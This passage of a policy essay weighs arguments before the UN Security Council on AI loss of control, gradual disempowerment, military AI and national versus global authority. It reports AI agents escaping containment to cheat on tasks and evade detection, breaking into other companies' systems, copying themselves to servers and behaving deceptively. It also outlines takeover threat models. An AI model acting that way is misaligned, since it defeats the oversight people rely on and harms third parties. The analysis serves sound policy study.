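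Carlsmith also thought his estimate might be too high, because detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. The estimate is more useful for showing where people disagree than as a measurement. Thorstad and Carlsmith differ mostly over whether alignment is hard and whether misaligned systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale, and better forecasts of computing progress would not resolve that disagreement.

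### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control even if no AI system plotted against anyone. It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. People have influence through voting and consumer choice, but also because governments depend on workers' taxes and companies depend on workers' labour and spending.

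Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas, for example, supply coffee to anyone who can pay, mostly out of self-interest. Consumers can pay mainly because they too do work that somebody values. If AI did most of that work more cheaply, consumers would by default lose their income, and businesses would have less reason to supply what they want.

Competition drives the process, because a firm that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind one that let AI systems make decisions faster. Young people would have less reason to train for work that machines might soon do, which would speed up the replacement of human workers. Companies that gained from this replacement could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, so people could not rely on the state to reverse it. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would also depend less on its citizens' consent.

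Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Either outcome could happen without AI being misaligned in the usual sense, because every system could do exactly what its owner asked and the result could still be something hardly anybody wanted.

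Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also starts with smaller harms. In this scenario, familiar social risks of AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs, aggravate one another and wear down institutions and public trust. Eventually a moderate shock sets off a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes the catastrophe in a single abrupt event. Kulveit's account requires neither a trigger nor a collapse, and the economy could keep growing throughout.

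Researchers do not always distinguish the two accounts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh does, with a critical event at the end, but illustrates it with a flowchart of a gradual disempowerment scenario, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford to live. Its practical conclusion applies to both accounts. No single system causes the harm, so much of the remedy has to come later, in how societies adopt AI and whether they meet people's needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts and points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. The accounts are weaker if wars, shortages or political resistance interrupt that progress.

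### Temporary and permanent failures

All these models describe severe outcomes, but "loss of control" can also refer to much milder failures. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions, found no consensus that policymakers could use, and proposed three grades. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control can cause great damage and is difficult, perhaps very costly, but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. An electricity company that discovers its agent has disconnected meters, and switches the agent off, has suffered a deviation. The failure would be bounded if the agent had spread to other countries' networks and removing it required months of blackouts.

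The scale is incomplete because it combines permanence and severity, which do not always occur together. A system might, for example, copy itself to untraceable servers and then do little harm. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already observed that an irreversible loss of control over some systems need not be catastrophic.

The successors to that interim report use narrower wording. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) spoke of systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole response framework on the difference between those two cases, because emergency services can prepare for a costly recovery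 but not for an impossible one. The UN Scientific Panel's definition covers many more cases, because it requires only that people cannot "reliably" stop a system. A diplomat who quotes the Panel and a scientist who quotes the safety report may therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether control has already been lost.

Bengio and colleagues also consider only active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. They set aside passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. Kulveit's concern is close to this passive kind. The active kind depends on Bengio's three conditions: capability, a propensity to undermine control, and opportunity. To meet the first condition, an AI system would probably need to be able to plan over the long term, deceive people and keep copies of itself running, among other things.

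Governments can most readily influence the opportunity for loss of control, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing could rent servers for copies of itself, while a customer-service chatbot normally could not. Keeping agents away from power grids and banks would reduce the danger even if nobody solved the alignment problem, but would also forgo some of the benefits of using them there.

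The report does not give a single probability for loss of control. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others believe that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. In February 2026, before that summer's incidents, they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Researchers do agree that the risk needs measuring, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives loss-of-control risk assessment its own heading.

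### What would appear first

If the main threat model is right, the first signs should be small and clumsy. AI systems would exploit loopholes in tests, misreport what they had done or interfere with attempts to stop them, and people would usually catch them. Carlsmith expects many such warning shots. He also thinks worse failures could plausibly follow, in which AI systems stole money or seized infrastructure before people contained them. Each incident could prompt product recalls, new laws or international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors.

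If the signs then become rarer, developers may have fixed the problem, or the systems may have become better at hiding it. Test results alone would look the same in both cases. Evidence from the models' internal workings, or from tests that the systems could not recognise as tests, would be more informative than a long run of good behaviour.

Accumulative risk would first appear as a series of seemingly separate problems, such as a market disruption, a wave of convincing fakes and a cyberattack on a hospital, each with its own explanation. Slower recovery by institutions each time would be the telling sign, and no laboratory test could reveal it.

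Gradual disempowerment would look like success for some time. In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national output for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues would expect that share to fall while the economy grew quickly and most people perhaps lived better than before. A falling share would not prove that people were being disempowered, because it can have other causes and governments can redistribute the gains. The Security Council would also have no incident to discuss, no attacker to name and no obvious date on which to meet.

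## The case that loss of control is a threat to international peace

Yoshua Bengio made the fullest case to the Security Council that losing control of AI would endanger international peace, first in 2025 and again in 2026, when he could point to real incidents. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, António Guterres, Jean-Noël Barrot and the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, have each supplied parts of the same argument. None of them set it out formally, but their statements fit together roughly like this:

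1. Nobody can yet guarantee that capable AI agents will stay under human control.
2. The harm from a failure would cross borders.
3. No state could contain it alone.
4. Competition discourages developers from being careful.
5. The danger therefore belongs with the body responsible for collective security.

### Why nobody can promise control

Bengio told the Council in 2025 that scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people", according to the United Nations press summary. He said that if past trends continued, AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. Without scientific guarantees of safety, it might then operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", according to the United Nations transcript. The Scientific Panel, which he co-chairs, later found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control,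 Rudaw reported.

This is a fairly modest claim. Bengio asked governments to plan for a loss of control even if its probability is small, because of how much harm it could do. His argument does not require proof that control will fail. Aircraft regulators similarly require a manufacturer to show that a new model is safe before it carries passengers, without anyone first having to prove that it will crash.

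Altman accepted a demanding standard too. He told the Council that a risk of catastrophe was unacceptable whether people put it at 10%, 1% or 0.1%, according to *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, a detailed account of his speech on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He added that companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can control it. If Bengio is right about the science, this rule might forbid training the most capable systems. Altman did not draw that conclusion. A strong case is less than a guarantee, so what the rule forbids depends largely on how strong the case has to be and who judges it.

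Altman and Bengio also have different failures in mind. Altman fears that AI will advance too fast for people to follow or intervene, especially once AI does more of AI development. Amodei has a similar worry. Bengio describes a failure he believes has already begun. In his 2026 briefing, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had tried to avoid detection. Researchers disagree about how much those incidents prove, but a government that accepts Bengio's account has a reason to act on today's systems, while one that accepts only Altman's could wait for clearer signs of acceleration.

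### Why it would be an international problem

Bengio told the Council that the threat "does not respect the borders we defend". AI agents work over the internet, so an agent that leaves its test environment can reach a computer abroad as easily as one nearby. One example is the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website. The prominent attack on Hugging Face is a weaker example because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies.

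Bengio and Amodei both said that no state can cope alone. The Indian Express quoted Amodei as saying, "No leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone." This claim is most convincing once a system has already escaped. If an agent had copied itself to servers in five countries, police in each country could seize only the servers on their own territory, and the agent would keep running if one government was slow or unwilling to act. Defending against an attack may also require foreign help. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese AI model against OpenAI's agents because it was less restricted than comparable American ones.

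The claim is less convincing about prevention. The United States could make a failure much less likely by regulating the companies within its borders, although it could not regulate developers in China.

The speakers contradict one another on competition. Bengio said that the companies describe themselves as locked in a race, and he rejected this as an excuse because the race is "the product of choices" they made. But Altman told the same meeting that OpenAI did not believe it was trapped in a race, and that it had slowed down on its own before and would do so again, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

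If both are right, competition can tempt companies to be reckless but does not force them to be. A company that delays a model for safety testing bears all the losses from the delay, while everybody, including its rivals, benefits from a safer world. Bengio thinks that the companies can slow down but that nobody should count on it. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, but added that the risks would remain "bigger than any one company", meaning that one careful developer cannot protect the world from a careless one. Whether the Council could change these incentives is a separate question.

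### From international cooperation to the Security Council

The argument so far supports cooperation between states but does not explain why the Security Council should be involved. Air pollution and banking crises also cross borders, and governments cannot solve them alone, but other bodies usually deal with them.

The case also needs a fifth premise, that losing control of AI could do harm on the scale of a war or worse. Someone who thinks loss of control would at worst resemble a large cyberattack could accept the first four premises and still send the problem to a technical agency. Amodei, who considered the risks grave enough for the Council, came closest to stating the fifth. Zee News reported that he called the subject "the most important global security issue facing the world today".

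Barrot said the international community must now regulate AI, "just as with the atom back then", according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026) in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, a report for the Associated Press. The comparison helps convey how severe the threat could be, but it is less helpful for choosing which institution should respond. States supervise civilian nuclear technology mainly through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can refer a country to the Council if it breaks its commitments. Greece, an elected member of the Council in 2026, proposed a similar division of labour for AI, in which the Council would examine the consequences for peace and security without replacing the bodies that write technical rules, according to FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table*.

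Miliband said that the Council was the right place because it exists to address "the greatest collective challenges of our time". The full text of his speech, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), never mentions loss of control. He spoke of preventing disaster and making AI development safe, and when he called for stronger defences, the only danger he specified was misuse. His argument rested on governments' first duty, to protect their people, which they "cannot outsource to private companies". He said the technology's founders had themselves warned that preventing disaster could not be left to them.

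Guterres's support for this case is uncertain. In 2025 he asked the Council for human control over the use of force, which is a separate issue from losing control of AI. He came closer to Bengio's view at a UN conference in Geneva in July 2026, when he said that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone could keep up with, including the people building it. In the same speech, published in the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he objected to an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". But he took his main request of September 2026 to the General Assembly, where he asked for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. That request supports international rules, but the Council need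 not be the body that makes them.

France used both kinds of argument. In August 2026 Barrot warned of a creature that would escape its creator, according to KultureGeek's *La France reconnaît que l'Europe "a pris du retard" sur l'IA*. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reported that, nine days before the meeting, France stressed the need to discuss the "existential threat" that AI might pose to humanity. Yet France based its case for involving the Council on misuse, specifically the spread of dangerous expertise. This argument was probably easier to win, because the Council has long dealt with terrorism and the spread of weapons. Bengio's argument, unlike France's case for involving the Council, would still apply if every user of AI had good intentions.

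### What the speakers ask for

Each speaker proposed measures for governments or developers, and most of them would work without a binding order from the Council.

| Speaker | Testing | Oversight | Incidents | Limits on developers or states | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy | Scientific independence from the companies | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Licences and liability insurance for frontier AI; no system that could cause large-scale harm | Bengio |
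| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities, risks and safeguards | Countries compare evidence and verify compliance | Fast, accurate reporting; secure channels for sharing new threats | Each government decides how to write the standards into law | IT之家 |
| Amodei | Common global tests for loss of control and misuse | States assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments | Notification of incidents that matter to global security | Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Xinhua |
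| Guterres | Cooperation on testing and safeguards | Credible and independent oversight | Leading AI countries share information about new risks | A multilateral framework for managing risks | The Journal |
| Miliband | Rigorous testing under a single set of global standards | Governments can see what companies are doing | Stronger cyber defences and protection of critical infrastructure | None specified | Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office |
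| Barrot | Evaluation before deployment and monitoring afterwards | Common rules and ways to ensure compliance | Notification, with information shared between states | None specified; he denied wanting to hold back progress | KultureGeek; El Balad |

Common testing and incident reporting have the widest support, but the timing of the tests matters. Barrot wants evaluation before deployment. One of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face had not yet been released, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Bengio's demand for proof before training would cover such a case, but it would cost developers far more and assumes that experts can judge a system that does not exist yet.

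Licensing would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to satisfy a regulator before going ahead, as makers of medicines do. Under ordinary liability law, they can go ahead and may have to pay for damage later. Bengio also wants compulsory insurance, which would give developers a financial reason to be careful, since insurers could charge more for riskier systems. But insurers can use past claims to price a data breach, and they have no such record for an irreversible loss of control.

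Verification is supposed to make agreements possible between governments that do not trust each other. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that states would need technical ways to check compliance, as they had for nuclear weapons, and that researchers were working on software and hardware to do this. Amodei offered to start with his own company, Anthropic, and according to FrenchWeb proposed giving outside evaluators access much like a food inspector's. FrenchWeb asked who would appoint the evaluators, what they would be allowed to see and who could enforce their findings.

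Amodei's narrow agreements are probably the easiest to negotiate, because no government wants to defend biological terrorism. But his main example concerns misuse, so a treaty against AI-designed pathogens could work perfectly and still leave the risk of losing control of an AI agent unchanged.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines goes further and asks the UN for enforced global controls by the end of 2026. Bengio presented the call to the Council in September 2025, a few days after he and some 200 others, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, endorsed it. A red line is something that AI systems or their users must never do, whatever the benefits. For example, a rule might forbid anyone to operate a system that copies itself to other computers without permission. The signatories argued that some advanced systems had already behaved deceptively while people were giving them more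 autonomy, according to Briefly's *AI experts urge UN to draw red lines around the tech*.

Governments could agree on red lines, such as a ban on AI systems copying themselves, without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Enforcement would still require tests that show when a system has crossed a line or is able to, so it depends on the same unfinished work on verification. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines on 7 September 2026. He addressed the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Those countries could agree on limits without the Security Council.

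Latvia made one of the few proposals for the Council itself, suggesting that an informal group of experts continue the Council's work on AI. This is a small step compared with the danger the briefers described.

### Whether the company heads' interests discredit the warning

Altman and Amodei sell the technology they warn about. A warning that AI could endanger humanity also implies that their products are extraordinarily powerful, and rich companies could meet strict rules more easily than new competitors could. In the same speech to the Council, Amodei said Anthropic believed it had the best record in the industry for preventing these risks, a claim that also promotes the company.

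Critics can also point to their conduct. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week since their leaders first called to "pace the frontier". Altman's view of regulation has also changed. He had once called for oversight, then said in 2025 that overly tight regulation could hold the United States back, and by February 2026 said that the world "urgently" needed safeguards, according to AFP's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026).

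Accused of protecting his market position, Altman replied that standards must not lock in existing companies and must work for both open and closed models. Nobody has written these standards yet, so it is hard to give his promise much weight.

Bengio's reply is better because it does not depend on trusting the companies. He told the Council that he understood why people suspected "a marketing stunt", but that many independent experts had validated the dangerous behaviour. He also accused the companies of taking reckless risks and called for licensing and insurance requirements that would cost them money. Bengio has some interest of his own, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI designs, and has asked governments to fund more such research. But he has no commercial reason to make OpenAI's models sound powerful.

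The objection therefore most weakens the case made by Miliband, who told the Council that the founders' warnings could not be ignored "because they are right" and offered no other evidence. It does little to weaken an argument based on records of what AI agents did, provided that outsiders can examine those records. Delangue asked for such access when he suggested that companies should have to share full traces of their agents' actions. He too has an interest, as his company promotes open AI, but more disclosure would help test everyone's claims, including his.

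### Whether domestic law should come first

If the makers of a product say it may be dangerous, the obvious first step is for their own government to regulate it. Without help from the UN, Congress could require OpenAI and Anthropic to get a licence, carry insurance and report incidents. The United States told the Council in 2026 that governments should concentrate on building this kind of national capacity.

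Most of the proposals do depend on national law. Altman would let each government decide how to put common standards into effect, and national regulators would have to issue Bengio's licences. France's own record gives the objection some support. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* reports that a French bill imposing cybersecurity duties on about 15,000 organisations is almost two years past its European deadline, and that the National Assembly took it off the agenda again the day before a debate planned for 7 October 2026. The bill covers cybersecurity in general rather than frontier AI, but its delay shows that a government can be slow to legislate at home on a danger it takes seriously abroad.

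The main reply is that a developer's host country receives much of the profit and tax revenue, while people everywhere share the risk. Its government may therefore accept more danger than the rest of the world would choose. Australians cannot vote for the American officials who decide how carefully OpenAI must contain its agents. Bengio also appealed to sovereignty in 2025, when he warned states not to cede theirs to AI companies "or the models they deploy". On this view, international rules would protect other countries' right to decide what risks they run.

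Strict law in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, and some developers might move abroad. Domestic law is necessary on almost any version of the argument, but the speakers have a good case that it is not enough. Their case that the Security Council must do what domestic law cannot is weaker. The Council would be most useful if a state could not or would not restrain a dangerous developer on its territory. This is most likely to happen in the United States or China, and each could veto the Council's response.

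## The case that the danger lies in how people use AI

Most governments that addressed the Security Council on AI in September 2025 worried about how people would use it. They spoke of armies that let software choose targets, hackers who attack power stations, propagandists and terrorists. Taken to its conclusion, this view implies that the Council should deal with human conduct, as it always has, and that warnings about machines escaping control are at best a distraction.

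### Less time to decide

Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, gave the most concrete account of how AI could make war more dangerous. He told the Council that during that year's fighting between India and Pakistan, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions and fast dual-capable cruise missiles against another for the first time. Loitering munitions are drones that circle an area until they find a target, and dual-capable missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

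According to the United Nations transcript, Asif concluded that AI makes it easier for governments to resort to force, shortens the time they have to decide, and combines cyberattacks, physical attacks and information warfare in unpredictable ways.

The loss of time matters most for escalation. Suppose a country detects a missile a few minutes before impact, and its commanders cannot tell whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional. If an AI system recommends a response within seconds, delaying it to call the other government starts to look risky. The other government knows this, so it has a reason to automate its own response or strike first, which could start a larger war that neither side wants.

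Asif spoke for one side in the conflict, and he did not show that AI had made any of the decisions in it. Fast missiles also shortened warning times long before AI did. His example shows that nuclear-armed states are using more autonomous weapons against each other, but it does not show that AI brought these two states closer to nuclear war.

The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, also warned that AI could lower the threshold for escalation, but he did not want states to give up military AI. He said that hostile actors were racing ahead and that Greece and its partners therefore had to invest in defensive uses under human oversight. He denied that this was a call for an arms race. But most governments describe their own weapons as defensive, and if each reasons this way, they could start the race that Asif feared.

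Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, was more concerned with moral responsibility. She said soldiers who do terrible things sometimes feel guilty, but algorithms and armed drones have no conscience, and nobody can beg them for mercy. She also passed on an expert's warning that armies might use autonomous weapons to deflect blame for their decisions.

These leaders proposed fairly ordinary steps for the Council. Slovenia asked for regular briefings from the Secretary-General on AI developments that affect peace. Portugal suggested practical guides to AI in conflicts, and help for UN missions that face disinformation campaigns. Guyana said that warring parties were using AI to evade the Council's sanctions, and that the Council could use AI to catch them. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, went furthest, suggesting that the Council could lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict and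 enforce limits on its use against people.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

António Guterres asked the Council in 2024 and again in 2025 for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. He wanted a legally binding agreement by 2026, a deadline governments will almost certainly miss.

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. A group of government experts was asked to draft elements of a possible agreement. It finished three years of work on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its final report by consensus, its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting. By then, 76 states had said they wanted to move on to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

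Around 100 countries supported binding rules at the convention's review conference in November, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years working on possible rules, without settling whether they would be binding. Its president said the conference agreed to "develop" a text because some delegations refused to "negotiate" one, Yeni Şafak reported in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

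The convention's rules let any party block an agreement. In 2025, Russia told the Council that military AI belonged in specialised forums such as the Geneva group, where more states could take part. Advocacy groups now blame Russia more than any other country for obstructing the Geneva talks, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### The General Assembly's resolutions

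The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so it has been able to go further, but it can only make recommendations. It first took up military AI in 2024. Until then, governments had discussed the subject in smaller groups outside the UN, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to its catalogue entry. The resolution begins by affirming that international law, including the UN Charter and the laws of war, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The dangers it lists are an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation and the spread of the technology to armed groups, according to a UN summary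 of the committee stage. These dangers all concern what states and armed groups might do with AI.

At that committee stage, only North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that a year later the United States joined Russia in voting in committee against a follow-up resolution and a new one on nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted both resolutions. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reported that the follow-up led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first gathering on military AI under UN auspices.

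The nuclear resolution demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain and France, but not China.

The view that the danger lies in how people use AI may seem odd, because one of the few limits on military AI that rival powers have endorsed is to leave a decision to people. Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council in December 2024 that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the month before that only humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Manila Times' *Blinken warns of AI threat to world peace, security if misused* (2024).

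But the resolution covers more than that decision. Command and communications systems include the sensors and software a president uses to find out whether an attack has begun. A government could promise that a person will always give the launch order and still let AI produce most of the information that person relies on. If the information were wrong and there were only minutes to check it, the promise would protect much less than it seems to. This difference in scope could explain some of the opposition, though governments also vote against disarmament texts for other reasons.

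### Scientists who gave loss of control less weight

Yann LeCun made the strongest scientific case to the Council against worrying about loss of control. According to the official United Nations record, he said in December 2024 that there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk". He did not think they posed a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He argued that existing systems did not understand the physical world, had no persistent memory and could not really reason or plan.

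He did expect AI to surpass human intellectual abilities eventually, perhaps within a decade or two. But he expected those systems to have a very different design and to "do our bidding and remain under our control". He said guardrails would shape their behaviour much as laws would shape people's behaviour if nobody could break them.

LeCun's first argument was about the systems of 2024, and it is much weaker now. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, which shows that agents can plan well enough to cause trouble. His second argument is about future designs, so those agents do not refute it. But the comparison with unbreakable laws holds only if engineers will know how to build guardrails that a very capable system cannot get around, and LeCun and Yoshua Bengio disagree about whether they will.

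LeCun is also an awkward ally for people who think misuse is the real danger. Minutes after Guterres warned that AI-generated content was making truth indistinguishable from lies, LeCun told the same meeting that predictions of a flood of AI-generated disinformation were "clearly overblown". He also asked governments not to let regulation hinder open-source models, of which Meta, his employer at the time, was a leading producer.

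Fei-Fei Li, who spoke after LeCun, gave loss of control less weight but did not argue against it. She named algorithmic bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems as the risks researchers had identified, and said much about their scale and impact remained unknown.

Yejin Choi told the Council in 2025 that the industry had committed to one method, training ever larger models on ever more data, and that only a handful of companies in a few countries could afford it. This narrowed both the science and the range of people who shaped it. The leading models also worked less well in many languages other than English, and she did not think developers could fix this with later patches. She wanted smaller systems that learn from less data and can detect the limits of their knowledge, along with public computing resources for universities and poorer countries.

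None of this contradicts Bengio, who also warned of concentrated power. But a government that followed Choi's advice would pay for shared data and computers, while one that followed Bengio's would spend more on safety research and ways to verify agreements.

### How well the argument holds up

Together, the speakers' statements support a three-part argument against focusing on loss of control, though no speaker made all of it. The first part is that AI is already causing harm in wars and cyberattacks. The second is that identifiable people are responsible and existing law covers what they do. The third is that an autonomous takeover is conjecture, and time spent on it is taken from people who are being hurt now.

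There is evidence that AI is already contributing to harm, but less than the speeches suggest. AI's role in wars and cyberattacks is much less well documented than the wars and attacks themselves. Countries are already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But activists themselves told ABC News that armed drones had struck targets independently only in some instances, and that armies had not deployed them widely. Nawrocki said that Poland had confirmed more than 100,000 incidents in a year of attacks from hostile countries, but he did not say how many involved AI. Sierra Leone's foreign minister complained to the same meeting of "a clear lack of empirical data" on AI in conflicts and asked for a global survey.

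Responsibility for how people use AI is easier to assign than responsibility for a pure loss of control. A government or an armed group decides to buy a weapon and send it into battle, and the Council has long experience of condemning and punishing both. Pirc Musar made the same point about software, saying that a human being wrote the code behind every algorithm. But she also warned about armies deflecting blame, which autonomy can make easier. If a drone attacks a wedding, the commander can blame the software, the manufacturer can blame the commander's instructions, and investigators may struggle to reconstruct what happened. Deepfakes and cyberattacks are also hard to attribute, which is partly why Guterres asked for quick and verified ways to trace disinformation to its source.

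Existing law also prohibits some harmful uses of AI. An army that deliberately attacks civilians breaks the laws of war whether a pilot or a program picks the target. But those laws do not settle how much a person must know about an attack, or how quickly they must be able to intervene, to count as controlling it. If they did, governments would have less need for a new treaty. Russia told the Council in 2025 that the specialised bodies had yet to agree on even basic terminology.

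The claim about distraction is the weakest part, because there is little sign that governments were making progress on autonomous weapons before warnings about superintelligence could have drawn them away. The Geneva talks have gone on for 14 years, according to Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the main obstacle in November 2026 was that military powers did not want binding rules. Council members had hardly discussed loss of control before 2026, yet they had not adopted a resolution on military AI. Some people also work on both problems. Tegmark, who spoke out against the delay in Geneva, is best known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI.

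The French meeting in September 2026 gives some support to the complaint about distraction, because none of its four briefers specialized in autonomous weapons. The Council meets on AI about once a year and cannot cover everything, so the choice of speakers matters. The complaint would be stronger if loss of control dominated every future meeting.

### Causes the two dangers share

Someone can accept everything Asif said about war and still worry about losing control of AI, because delegating decisions to AI under time pressure contributes to both dangers. A commander lets software decide because a human check would take too long, and a company supervises its AI agents less closely to keep up with a rival.

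In 2025, Russia's representative said that if states race to outdo their rivals in a poorly understood technology without working as hard to make it safe, they could threaten humanity's future as the arms race had. He was arguing for inclusive talks outside the Council, but his warning applies to civilian laboratories as well as armies.

Military use could also make a loss of control worse, because a misaligned system could do far more harm from inside a weapons network. Keeping AI out of nuclear command would therefore reduce the danger from both careless generals and misaligned systems.

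Other remedies help with only one of the two problems. Pakistan asked for communication between governments on how AI interacts with nuclear weapons, which could give commanders time to discover a false alarm. But it would do nothing about an agent that had learned the wrong goal in training. Solving the alignment problem would not by itself make war safer. A targeting system that did exactly what its operators intended would still leave less time for diplomacy, and a government could order it to attack civilians.

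## The case for national rather than global authority

The United States and Russia have disagreed at the Security Council about how dangerous AI is, but both wanted national governments to keep authority over it. In September 2025 the American delegate dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'", while the Russian delegate said that a careless race to develop AI could threaten humanity's future. Their shared position therefore does not depend on whether a loss of control is likely. A government could believe everything Yoshua Bengio told the Council and still oppose giving any international body power over AI developers.

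### How the American position changed

In 2023 the United States warned the Council against using AI to censor or repress people, ThePrint reported. Antony Blinken, who chaired the meeting of December 2024, was also worried about misuse, and pointed to Joe Biden's agreement with China on nuclear decisions. Biden's government supported such shared norms and had launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The Greek prime minister later listed that declaration among the efforts producing international rules, according to the United Nations transcript of the 2025 debate. But Biden's government also restricted exports of AI technology, and its "diffusion framework" put partners such as India in a second tier.

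Donald Trump's government reversed both policies. It repealed the export framework, and at a summit in Paris in February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance tried to move the discussion of AI "from safety to opportunity", as Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later put it in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kratsios told the Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He grouped worry about existential risk with concern for social equity and "climate catastrophism". He also presented a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology, on which allies could build their own systems.

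Trump made an exception to the rejection in his own speech to the UN that week, when he announced an international effort to stop research on biological weapons. The United States would pioneer an AI verification system for the effort, and the UN would have a "constructive role", according to WORLD's *Trump calls out UN and praises own peacemaking*. So the United States was willing to use international verification against a weapon, at least when it led the effort.

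Trump returned to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 and promised to encourage AI rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). He said that the United States led China "by a lot" and that whoever won the race for superintelligence would win outright. He mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all". But according to MeriTalk, he also said that the government would monitor the technology and could use existing law enforcement powers when necessary.

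Kratsios told the Council the next day that the administration had worked with the leading laboratories on testing new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for security flaws, and clarified which existing laws applied to harmful uses. In his view, none of this required international control.

It is less clear whether Kratsios answered the warnings about loss of control. Borenstein and Peltz report that he said worries about controlling AI are "not a reason to pause its further development". But according to dpa-AFX and Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he said this about the technology's rapid advance. If so, he was rejecting the argument that AI should slow down because it is moving fast, which is easier to dismiss than Bengio's claim that nobody knows how to guarantee control.

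His vocabulary widened the gap. He used "superintelligence" in his government's new sense, which let him call the United States "the leader in frontier superintelligence" and urge other countries to adopt it. Once the word also covers the software people use at work, a call to restrict superintelligence sounds like a call to restrict ordinary software.

### Kratsios's reasons

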